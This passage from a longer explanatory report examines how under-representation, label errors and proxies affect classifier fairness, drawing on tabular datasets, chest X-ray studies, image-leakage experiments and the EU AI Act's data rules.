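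If the same features imply the same chance of a positive label in both groups, a model can learn what it needs about one group from the other. Removing a group's examples does harm when that group follows a different pattern, when it has features that no other group has, or when so many examples are lost that the model gets worse in general. The last may apply to NIH, because women make up nearly half of its patients. The true positive rate fell from 0.44 to 0.39 for women and from 0.46 to 0.45 for men. Other researchers have found clearer effects in chest X-rays.

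Adult may be a case of missing features. It has a column for family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife". A model trained only on men can't learn how "wife" relates to income. That would explain why the gap was still 0.09 when a fifth of the women remained but jumped to 0.21 when all of them were removed, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap in true positive rate between them and married people, more so with a random forest than with logistic regression. The forest's true positive rate for unmarried people rose from 0.35 to 0.51, and the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The likely reason is the difference in base rates. About 45% of married people in the data earn more than $50,000, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained on both groups learns to treat signs of being unmarried as evidence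 against a high income. A model trained only on married people can't learn this, so it predicts high incomes for more unmarried people and correctly identifies more of those who have them.

It also produces more false positives. The gap in positive-prediction rates fell by about five percentage points, from 0.36 to 0.31. Since so few unmarried people are high earners, finding an extra 16% of them accounts for only about one of those five points. If predictions for married people hardly changed, the other four are false positives among unmarried people. The equal-opportunity gap doesn't include false positives, so by that measure the change looks like a pure improvement.

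### Flipping labels

Label bias had much larger effects. When the researchers flipped a fifth of women's positive labels in Adult, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as when they removed women altogether. In NIH, the same change raised it from 0.01 to 0.09. When they flipped all of the group's positive labels, the gap reached 0.55 in Adult and 0.48 in NIH. Almost all of the increase came from the group whose labels were flipped. In Adult, the true positive rate fell from 0.53 to 0.05 for women and from 0.61 to 0.60 for men.

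The earlier example of a lender showed that flipping a fifth of labels at random need not change any decisions, provided that the model can identify good borrowers with certainty. Real models are rarely that certain. Suppose a woman's features give her a chance p of a high income, and a fraction f of women's positive labels have been flipped. In the training data, women like her now seem to have a chance of only

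p × (1 − f).

If the model predicts positive when the estimated chance is above one half, and f is 0.2, a woman needs a true chance above 0.625 instead of 0.5. Women with true chances between those two numbers lose their positive predictions. If f is more than one half, no woman can reach the threshold. This is roughly what happened in Adult, where flipping 80% of women's positive labels produced a gap of 0.52, almost as large as the 0.55 from flipping all of them.

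In Compas, however, flipping every positive label of the black defendants lowered the gap slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. In Folktables, the gap rose only from 0.05 to 0.09.

### Why proxies decide where the damage falls

The calculation above assumes that the model can tell women from men. It has no column for sex, so it has to rely on proxies. Let w be the probability that a person with certain features belongs to the group with the flipped labels. If people with those features have the same true chance p in both groups, their apparent chance in the training data is

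p × (1 − f × w).

With perfect proxies, w is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The wrong labels then have their full effect on the group and none on anyone else, which creates a gap between the two. With no proxies, w equals the group's share of the training data for everyone, so the model lowers its estimate for both groups by the same proportion.

For example, suppose everyone has a true 0.7 chance of a positive label, and all of one group's positive labels are flipped. With perfect proxies, members of that group appear to have no chance, and the others keep their 0.7. With no proxies, everyone's apparent chance is 0.63 if the group makes up 10% of the data, and everyone still gets a positive prediction. If the group makes up 30%, the apparent chance is 0.49, and no one gets a positive prediction.

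Compas and Folktables have the weakest proxies of the eight cases, and their results fit this account. Non-white people make up 11% of Folktables. If there were no proxies, flipping all their positive labels would raise the true probability a person needs for a positive prediction from 0.5 to about 0.56. The true positive rate fell moderately in both groups, from 0.83 to 0.75 for white people and from 0.79 to 0.66 for non-white people.

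In Compas, where the group is much larger, the true positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for black defendants. Ceccon and colleagues list black defendants as 40% of the data, which would put the required chance at 0.83. They may have swapped the two groups' shares, because black defendants outnumber white ones by about three to two in ProPublica's file. With a share of 60%, a model without proxies could not predict any positives. A support vector classifier, another standard type of model, did predict that everyone would reoffend, so its equal-opportunity gap was exactly zero.

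The gap in Compas thus stayed stable despite a large loss for both groups. It looks stable only when inequality is measured as the difference between the groups' rates. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the logistic regression classified white defendants correctly 1.25 times as often as black defendants before the labels were flipped, and about three times as often afterwards. The difference between the two rates hardly changed because both had fallen so far.

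Across the eight cases, the correlation between proxy strength and the rise in the gap with all labels flipped is about 0.88. Eight cases is a small sample, and two of them come from the same dataset. Other factors also affect the gap. In Adult, the gap for unmarried people rose less than the gap for women, despite stronger proxies, because the model correctly identified only 29% of unmarried high earners to begin with, so that rate could fall by at most 29 percentage points.

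To test the role of proxies more directly, the researchers deleted features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the sensitive attribute. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues), a short version of the same study, plots the results for two cases. In Adult, proxy strength for sex fell from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.56 with five, and in Folktables it fell from 0.68 to 0.55. As the proxies weakened, flipping labels had less and less effect on the gap.

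The deleted features also help to predict the label, so this test removes information about both the group and the label. With five features left, a model may identify few high earners of either sex, and that alone would keep the gap small. A cleaner experiment would keep all the original features and add an artificial one that reveals the group more or less clearly. The researchers did build such a feature, by adding random noise to the sensitive attribute, but they used it only to check that their measure of proxy strength works. The case for proxies therefore rests on the arithmetic, the comparison between datasets and an imperfect intervention, which all support the same conclusion.

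### What happened to the predictions

Ceccon and colleagues also report the gap in positive-prediction rates, which measures behaviour bias. This gap often did not change with performance bias, or changed by a very different amount.

Flipping all positive labels raised the equal-opportunity gap for women in Adult by 0.47, but raised the gap in positive-prediction rates by only 0.07, from 0.18 to 0.25. The identity explains the difference. Only 11% of the women in the data are high earners, so the positive-prediction rate for women falls only slightly even when the classifier misses nearly all of them. In German, where 58% of the younger applicants are good risks, the two gaps grew by similar amounts, from 0.07 to 0.25 for equal opportunity and from 0.06 to 0.27 for positive-prediction rates.

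In Compas, corrupting every positive label of the black defendants shrank the logistic regression's behaviour gap from 0.26 to 0.12, because the model now predicted that most people in both groups would reoffend. With the support vector classifier, the behaviour gap disappeared. An auditor who looked only at gaps would have rated this classifier the fairest of all, although it had become useless.

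Removing a group could also change bias in behaviour without clearly changing bias in performance. When the researchers removed the patients with very dark skin, the behaviour gap in Fitzpatrick17k fell from 0.15 to 0.09. The equal-opportunity gap was 0.09 before and 0.11 after, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Is it better to leave a group out than to include it with wrong labels?

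Ceccon and colleagues suggest that removing the disadvantaged group may leave a smaller gap than including it with a fifth of its positive labels flipped. By their figures, removal gives the smaller gap in six of the eight cases.

Seven of these differences are no larger than one standard deviation between runs. The exception is unmarried people, for whom removal narrowed the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. But removal also narrowed that gap by 0.07 when every label was correct, so the wrong labels explain only about half of the advantage.

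One standard deviation is a strict test here, because an average over ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. The advantages of removal in Crime (0.11) and Fitzpatrick17k (0.05) are each about two standard errors, which is borderline. The published numbers are also inconsistent. In the main tables, the NIH gap was 0.06 with women removed and 0.09 with a fifth of their positive labels flipped, but the table of differences shows inclusion doing better by 0.03. Compas has a similar conflict. If the main tables are right, removal did at least as well as inclusion in all eight cases.

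The claim may well be right about the direction of the effect, but the evidence for a real benefit is strong only for unmarried people. Even for them, the measure does not count the extra false positives that removal probably caused. For women in Adult, the two options tied at 0.21, and both were much worse than including women with correct labels. The researchers warn against using their results as a reason to neglect inclusion.

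### Small samples and test labels

The flat results for German and Crime are weak evidence that the added bias had no effect, because both datasets are small. The starting gap was 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.13 in German, and 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.11 in Crime. German has 1,000 applicants, so a test set of a tenth of them contains about 19 people aged 25 or under, of whom about 11 are good risks. Changing one prediction among those 11 moves the group's true positive rate by nine percentage points. Crime has about 2,000 communities, and each test set contains only about 15 non-white communities with a positive label. A real change of five or even ten points could easily go unnoticed in either dataset.

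The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the other results too. They treat the ten runs as independent, but every run draws on the same people.

The test labels are another limitation. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased, by which they mean only that the sets are random samples of the original data with no bias added. Biases already in the data remain. Compas records arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. The NIH labels come from software that read radiologists' reports, so they may contain the radiologists' errors and the software's. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding label bias to data that already contain an unknown amount of it.

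In practice, developers usually have to test on data with the same label errors as their training data. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure called separation difference to warn of label bias in this situation. It compares how well a model ranks positives above negatives within each group, and how well it ranks positives from one group above negatives from the other. When they flipped labels in both the training and the test data, the measure rose in nearly every dataset but barely moved in Compas. A developer could therefore miss label bias in data like Compas, where it harms both groups. The measure can also give false alarms, because one group may be harder to predict. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from correct data about groups that really differ.

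### What this means for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them.

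These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the changes was that the technical standards were late. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows none to the requirements on representativeness, errors and bias.

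The experiments suggest that representativeness is a poor guide to whether a model will be fair. All the label-flipping experiments kept the disadvantaged group at its full share of the data, yet they produced gaps as large as 0.67. If a bank or a police force collects more records of a group from a source that mislabels its members, the data become more representative but also contain more wrong labels.

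However, Article 10's rules on data governance do cover labelling, and they require developers to state what they assume the data measure. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explicitly applies the standards of representativeness and freedom from errors to labels. The greater risk is in how companies and inspectors will apply the article. Counting the members of a group in a dataset is easy, but finding out whether their labels are wrong may require a second source of information about each person. A compliance check that concentrated on the counts would miss wrong labels, which were the more harmful problem in most of these experiments.

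Article 10 of the AI Act does not mention proxies. A developer needs to know who belongs to which group to measure proxies, but European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity or health. The Act already made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. It applies only where processing such data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

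There is also a limit to what inspecting the data can reveal. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that the Act does not define "bias", and that Article 10 regulates a system's input data, while most fairness measures apply to its outputs. In these experiments, the same fault in the labels produced a large gap between groups in Adult but lowered the true positive rate of both groups in Compas. A developer would have to train the model and test it on each group to see which had happened. Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring this. The technical documentation must include measures of potentially discriminatory impacts, and the instructions for use must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Meding expects technical standards to settle the details. Until then, developers have only non-binding advice, such as the *Data and data governance guideline*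 from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency.

Ceccon and colleagues' clearest practical recommendation is that developers with only a few well-labelled examples from a disadvantaged group should use them to test the model instead of training it. In their experiments, models often worked about as well for a group missing from the training data, but the researchers could establish this only because the test set included that group. Article 10 requires representative data for both training and testing, but it allows developers to meet the requirement through a combination of datasets. They may therefore be able to reserve scarce examples for testing.

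## Chest X-rays: when too few examples of a group do raise its error rate

The best evidence that a classifier works worse for a group missing from its training data comes from chest X-rays. Networks trained on only one sex diagnosed the other less well. Later studies also found that the share of women in the training data affected performance, but a gap between the sexes often remained when the data were balanced. Group size should matter most when the classifier needs a separate rule for a group and has few examples of that group to learn from.

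### The 2020 experiment

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect the fourteen conditions in the NIH dataset, such as pneumonia, hernia and an enlarged heart. They varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and tested each network on men and women separately. The male and female images contained the same number of cases of each disease, so different base rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data.

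The AUC was consistently lower for whichever sex was missing from the training data. This also held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays. When either sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with equal numbers. The article charts the losses with significance levels but does not state their average size.

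Replacing half the images in an all-female training set with images of men did not significantly reduce performance on women. Performance on men was likewise about as good with balanced training data as with only men. Extra examples of a group seem to help a lot when the group has few, but very little when it already has many. This fits the injection experiment on the same X-rays, where the gap grew clearly only once no women were left. Larrazabal and colleagues called on regulators to recommend gender balance explicitly.

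### Gaps that balanced data leave open

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the test on both datasets with training sets of 0%, 50% and 100% women. They used one image per patient, because a few patients had more than a hundred and could dominate the training. If group size alone caused the gaps, the networks would do better on each sex when it was the majority, but for most of the six diseases found in both datasets they did not. In the NIH data, the networks detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, better in men even after training only on women, while in CheXpert they detected it better in women.

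One suspected cause of the gap was breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed in the image. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every X-ray, but the gap remained. Anatomy also does not easily explain why the gap changed direction between datasets. The researchers also tested each network on the dataset it had not trained on. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever dataset the network had trained on, so at least part of the cause lay in the test data.

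Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely explanation in chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. In the NIH data, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which makes the men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, the shares were almost equal among patients with the disease, but 23.0% of men without it had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. A network that relies on the tube should therefore produce more false alarms among men in CheXpert. This difference between the datasets could explain why the gap changed direction.

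When the researchers equalised how often drains appeared in men and women in the CheXpert test set, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. A smaller gap may remain, and non-experts labelled some of the drains. But the result suggests that a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still produce unequal errors because some other feature is more common in one sex.

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) measured how much balanced sampling narrows the performance gap between men and women in networks that detect pneumonia. The test set had 250 men and 250 women with pneumonia, and the same numbers without it. The AUC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. Balancing the groups during training closed two fifths of the gap, reducing it from 0.045 to 0.027. Adversarial training, which discourages a network from encoding a patient's sex, reduced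 it to 0.003. Both estimates are uncertain by more than 0.04 in either direction, so it is unclear which method reduces the gap more.

The researchers also combined the two methods, and the effects on errors were mixed:

| Out of 250 patients | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases detected | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
| False alarms | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

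The gap in false positive rates shrank from about 7 percentage points to 2, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 2 to nearly 6. The networks' rate of positive predictions was at first 2.6 points higher for women than for men, and afterwards 1.6 points higher for men. Women and men have equal base rates in this test set, so both of these differences come entirely from errors. The decision threshold also moved from 0.462 to 0.425, so the training methods may not account for all of the change.

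### When group size should matter

As in the injection experiments, a group's own examples matter little if the same rule links features to labels in every group. If the rules differ, the effect of those examples depends on whether the classifier can use both rules.

The simplest case is a classifier that has to use one rule for everyone. *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022) describes a mathematical model of this case, and *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) works out how such a classifier changes during training. Each group is a cloud of points with its own spread and its own straight boundary between positives and negatives, but the classifier can draw only one straight boundary for all the groups. The model lets researchers vary three things separately: a group's share of the data, its spread, and the angle between the two groups' boundaries.

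In the version where both clouds have the same centre, a fully trained classifier ends up closer to the rule of the group with the larger value of

share of the data × standard deviation of the features.

More precisely, its direction is the sum of the two rules' directions, weighted by these products. Spread matters because points with larger feature values have more influence on the fit.

Suppose the two boundaries are 60 degrees apart, so the groups' rules give different labels to a third of cases. The error rates are then as follows.

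| Group B's share | Group B's spread | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | same as A's | 0% | 33% |
| 25% | same as A's | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | same as A's | 17% | 17% |
| 25% | three times A's | 17% | 17% |

If the two rules were identical, every error rate would be zero, whatever each group's share of the data. With different rules, the larger group has the lower error rate unless the smaller one has a much wider spread. Balancing the data equalises the error rates here by lowering group B's and raising group A's, which increases the total number of errors in a population where B is a minority. As in the lender example with balanced labels, the classifier predicts positive for half of each group in every row, so there is no behaviour gap.

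The model assumes a small learning rate and a classifier that adds up weighted features. It also assumes an unlimited supply of new training examples, so it leaves out another disadvantage of small groups, which is that a rule estimated from a few examples is unreliable. The model describes the end of training, but Jain and colleagues show that early on, the group with the wider spread has the advantage, and the groups' shares become important only later. They found the same order in a small network trained on everyday photographs. *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (2024) analyses another simple kind of network and likewise finds that increasing the minority's share does not necessarily improve the minority's results.

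Networks for chest X-rays are not limited to one rule, because they can usually tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, summarise experiments that Jones and colleagues published in 2023. Classifiers could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.98 or more, and race with about 0.94. From photographs of the retina, the AUC for sex was only 0.64. The chance of disease given an image can be written as

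P(disease | image) = Σ P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image),

where the sum runs over the groups. If the image is a perfect proxy for the group, only that group's term remains, and a flexible network can learn a separate rule for each.

This may be why balanced data reduced performance for men so little in the 2020 experiment. In the model with one boundary, group A's error rate rises from 0% to 17% as group B grows to half of the data. A network that can learn two rules does not have to compromise in this way, but it still needs enough examples of each group to learn that group's rule. Jones and Glocker report that mislabelling a quarter of the women with a disease in one X-ray dataset also lowered accuracy for men. They suspect that the network had learned separate rules for men and women, and so had fewer useful examples for each.

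### Predicting which groups need balancing

A network can recognise a group that does not need a different rule for diagnosis. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict when a group's share of the data affects results for that group. They took networks already trained on a random mixture of the groups and retrained the final layer on eleven datasets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, the network was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of the retraining data. On a set of skin images, retraining without images from one source lowered accuracy for that source by almost ten percentage points.

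The best predictor was how differently the network represented the two groups internally among people with the same label. The researchers measured this by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They proved that if this distance is at most ε for each label, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

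where the changes are between two classifiers trained on different mixtures of the groups, and both are taken without their sign. The proof assumes that the internal representation stays fixed. In experiments, the same relationship also appeared when they retrained the whole network or trained one from scratch.

The bound also holds only if base rates are equal or accuracy is measured with equal weight on both labels. Suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and that the images contain no information about illness. A classifier trained only on group A predicts that everyone is ill, and one trained only on group B predicts that nobody is. In a population with equal numbers from each group, both classifiers are right half the time, and ε is 0. Yet the first is right for 90% of group A and the second for only 10%. The true positive rate falls from 1 to 0 for both groups. Changing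 the mixture matters here only because it changes the share of ill patients in the training data.

Alloula and colleagues then tested two large networks already trained on more than a million images each. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy within the groups by two or three percentage points. The 2020 experiment found a larger effect of sex balance, but its networks had started from everyday photographs and, in the most extreme tests, were trained on X-rays of only one sex. A network that has already learned from X-rays of both sexes probably has less to gain from balanced data. In Alloula and colleagues' tests, the effect of a group's share of the data was up to ten times larger when they trained more than the final layer.

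Their result for older patients is also a reason to be cautious about comparisons that do not vary the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports worse results for the youngest and oldest patients, who are also the rarest in the data. This may be because they are rare or because their X-rays are harder to classify.

### Equal rankings and unequal errors

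A classifier can also rank patients about equally well in every group and still have error rates that differ between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 classifiers for chest X-rays at two American hospitals. Within each hospital, no classifier had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But false positive rates differed significantly between these groups for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

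Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed cases. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the classifiers typically flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients. They detected 50% of the cases among Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% among white patients. We would expect this pattern if one group's scores were lower overall, as they were in some of the course-pass models.

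The lack of a significant difference in AUC does not rule out a moderate loss from having too few examples. At the first hospital, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before the correction for multiple tests.

Balancing the image networks' training data did not remove the differences in false positives. The median within-hospital difference was 0.089 for networks trained on the natural mixture of patients, 0.096 for those trained on equal numbers from each racial category, and 0.093 for a network with random weights. However, Lotfinia and colleagues fitted the final classifiers to an unbalanced pool, so the experiment does not show what balancing that pool would do.

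They recommend checking each group's threshold before retraining a model, though they did not test this remedy or identify what shifts the scores. One possible cause is that the groups have different base rates, as married and unmarried people do in Adult. Including equal numbers of patients from each group would not remove that difference. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) shows how much the threshold can matter for rare findings. Two versions of a classifier ranked patients identically but missed different shares of cases because the researchers had chosen the thresholds by different rules.

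### Moving to a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. They measured how well each model's internal features predicted age, race and sex, and compared this with the gaps in its error rates between groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models recognising X-rays with no finding, and 0.59 for sex in models detecting a collapsed lung. This does not prove that the encoding caused the gaps. Disease becomes more common with age, so a model could encode age because it helps predict disease, and the different disease rates could separately produce unequal errors.

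Resampling to balance the groups reduced the gaps in some cases. Methods that gave more weight to the group with the worst results, or removed information about groups from the features, could close gaps with little loss of overall AUC. But for the no-finding task, smaller gaps in error rates came with larger differences in calibration.

These improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared gaps in Boston with gaps in other datasets for 16 combinations of task and sensitive attribute. In five, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another test, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate on CheXpert images. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The model and its training data were the same for both sets of images,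 so the new gap came from the change of hospital.

Mixing hospitals in one test can also create an apparent gap between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC, although none did within either hospital. The racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

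## Photographs of men and women: biased behaviour after the data were balanced

The X-ray studies balanced the number of people in each group. A stricter method is to balance every label, so that men and women appear equally often with each activity or object and there is no base-rate gap. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tried this on photographs of people. The networks' outputs still revealed gender, in one collection almost as clearly as before balancing. Later experiments with artificial groups found no such effect. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things, and partly because balancing the labels does not balance the rest of the image.

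### Leakage

Wang and colleagues used two collections of photographs, imSitu and COCO. Each picture in imSitu shows a person doing one labelled activity, such as cooking or repairing something. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. Both collections are skewed by gender. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, and earlier networks trained on these pictures predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

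The researchers trained a second classifier, which they call an attacker, to guess a person's gender without access to the picture. Its success rate measures label leakage when it receives only the true labels, and model leakage when it receives only a network's outputs. The attackers work with equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. Both figures are minimum estimates, because a better attacker might guess correctly more often.

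The two rates are not directly comparable, because networks make mistakes, and random mistakes would weaken any link between output and gender. The researchers therefore added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. They then calculated

amplification = model leakage − leakage from equally inaccurate labels.

Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true labels that the network finds. The networks in the table predicted activities or objects, not gender.

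| | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced | COCO, original | COCO, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 24,301 | 14,684 | 22,826 | 6,156 |
| Label leakage | 68.3% | 54.0% | 67.7% | 53.2% |
| Label leakage with random errors | 56.5% | 53.2% | 60.5% | 52.9% |
| Model leakage | 76.9% | 74.8% | 70.5% | 63.2% |
| Amplification (points) | 20.5 | 21.6 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| F1 score | 40.1 | 33.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |

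In imSitu, balancing brought label leakage close to chance but reduced model leakage by only about two points. The outputs revealed less about gender, but amplification rose slightly because leakage from the inaccurate labels fell further, by three points. In COCO, balancing reduced model leakage more, by seven points.

Partial balancing was even less effective. When each gender could appear at most twice as often as the other with any activity, label leakage in imSitu stayed at 68.2%. An attacker only has to learn which gender appears more often with each activity, and it can learn that from a ratio of two to one.

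The researchers balanced the data by discarding 40% of the training pictures in imSitu and 73% in COCO, and the F1 scores fell by 6 and 11 points respectively. They don't report results for a network trained on an equally small but unbalanced set, so it is hard to separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less data.

### Features without labels

Wang and colleagues think the remaining leakage comes from unlabelled features, such as children in cooking scenes. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a network can learn to treat a child as evidence of cooking. Children also appear more often with women than with men, so the network will predict cooking more often for women.

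Suppose a balanced training set has 200 pictures of women and 200 of men, and half of each group shows cooking. Children appear in 50 of the pictures of women cooking, 20 of men cooking, 30 of women doing something else and 5 of men doing something else. Cooking is therefore the correct label for 67% of the pictures with a child and 44% of those without. A classifier that predicted cooking whenever a child appeared would predict it for 80 of the women (40%) and 25 of the men (12.5%). Because the true rate of cooking is the same for both groups, the identity implies that the whole behaviour gap of 27.5 points consists of errors. Children act as a proxy for gender in this example, and balancing the activity labels does not remove them from the pictures.

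Experiments that hide the person support this account. When the researchers blacked out a box around each person in imSitu, an attacker could still guess gender from the network's outputs 63% of the time, compared with 53% from labels that were as inaccurate as those outputs. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that backgrounds alone contain cues to gender that carry over from one collection to another. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) trained a network to predict gender on a balanced part of COCO. As they hid more of the person, the network relied more on objects that were not among the balanced labels, such as skis and ski poles.

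Wang and colleagues got much better results by discouraging the network from encoding gender than by balancing the data. They used adversarial training, the method that also narrowed the gap between men and women in pneumonia detection. On the original imSitu data, it cut amplification from 20.5 points to 6.6, and the F1 score fell by only about two points. Combining it with balanced data cut amplification to 4.6 points, but the F1 score dropped to 30.4.

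The original amplification of 21.6 points probably overstates the difference in what the network predicts, because label leakage and model leakage were measured from different kinds of input. The attacker that measured label leakage received yes-or-no labels, while the attacker that measured model leakage received the network's raw scores for every activity, more than 200 numbers per picture. Those scores could reveal gender even if the network's final choice of activity was the same for men and women. This doesn't undermine the comparison of model leakage before and after balancing, because both figures come from raw scores.

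Tokas and colleagues repeated the measurement with nine networks on a balanced version of imSitu, and leakage amplification was close to zero for all of them. Their own measure, which tests how well gender predicts the network's output, never exceeded 0.34 on a scale that runs to 100. The two studies used different networks and attackers, so the raw scores may not be the only reason for the disagreement. The networks still responded to gender internally, four of them more strongly and five less strongly than networks trained on unbalanced data.

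### Amplification under controlled conditions

Real photographs contain too many unlabelled features for researchers to control. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, therefore created artificial groups. They took standard collections of small images, one of clothing and another of 100 kinds of object, and randomly chose half of the categories to count as positive. They inverted some images, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted images formed one group and normal images the other.

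The researchers inverted positive images with probability ½ − ε and negative ones with probability ½ + ε. The base rates of the inverted and normal groups differ by 2ε. If ε is 0, inversion gives no information about the label. If ε is 0.3, 20% of inverted images are positive, compared with 80% of normal ones. If ε is 0.5, inversion determines the label.

They measured amplification with a formula from *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), which was a response to flaws in an earlier measure. With two groups and two classes, it simplifies to

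amplification = ½ × (behaviour gap − base-rate gap),

where both gaps count as positive in the direction of the base-rate gap. By the identity, this is half the gap in net over-prediction.

On the clothing images, amplification was zero when the data were unbiased, rose as the bias grew, and returned to zero when the bias was complete and could not increase further. The curve for the object images was similar, except that the networks slightly reduced the bias when it was complete, probably because they could not always distinguish inverted images from normal ones.

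At intermediate levels of bias, amplification also depended on the network and its training:

- Capacity: amplification was high in very small networks, lower in medium-sized ones, and somewhat higher again in large ones. A small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion. A large one can learn both signals and use the group to make its predictions more confident.
- Amount of data: amplification was highest for training sets of intermediate size. With very few images, the networks did not learn the bias reliably enough to amplify it.
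- Training time: with ε at 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training, then declined, and rose slightly near the end.

The early peak seems to occur because inversion is easier to recognise than the object. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two, so that the network had to recognise inversion and the objects defined the groups, the network reduced the bias in the early stages instead of amplifying it. They also blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. Networks reduced the bias when the group was faint and amplified it when the group was much clearer than the class.

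Amplification was lowest when weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, was almost three times as high as the value that maximised accuracy.

### Two results for balanced data

In the controlled study, amplification disappeared when the data were unbiased, whereas Wang and colleagues found as much of it after balancing as before. The main difference between the studies is in the images. Hall and colleagues decided at random which images to invert, so with ε at 0 nothing else in a picture was connected with its group. In photographs of real people, balancing the activity doesn't change the clothing, backgrounds or companions, such as the children in the kitchen, so these can still be connected with gender.

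The measures also differ. The directional formula needs a base-rate gap to determine the direction of bias. If the gap is exactly zero, the terms cancel and the result is zero however differently the classifier treats the groups. The zero in the controlled study is therefore weak evidence by itself that the networks had nothing to amplify, and the random inversion is stronger evidence.

An example from Tokas and colleagues shows how much the formula can miss. They made a balanced version of the COMPAS data, with 874 defendants for each combination of race (black or white) and outcome (reoffended or not). They trained a decision tree on age and four variables that counted earlier offences, without race. The tree predicted that 46% of black and 34% of white defendants would reoffend, a gap of 11 percentage points, although both groups had the same reoffending rate in the balanced data. The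 directional measure was exactly 0 despite this gap.

On the unbalanced data, the labels differed by 14 points but the tree's predictions by 7. The behaviour gap was larger after the labels were balanced, though this compares just two trees and chance could explain part of the difference. Earlier offences probably play the same role here as the children in the photographs. If black defendants have more recorded offences than white defendants with the same outcome, a tree that relies on those records will rate black defendants as riskier even when the outcomes are balanced.

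### Why classifiers exaggerate a skew

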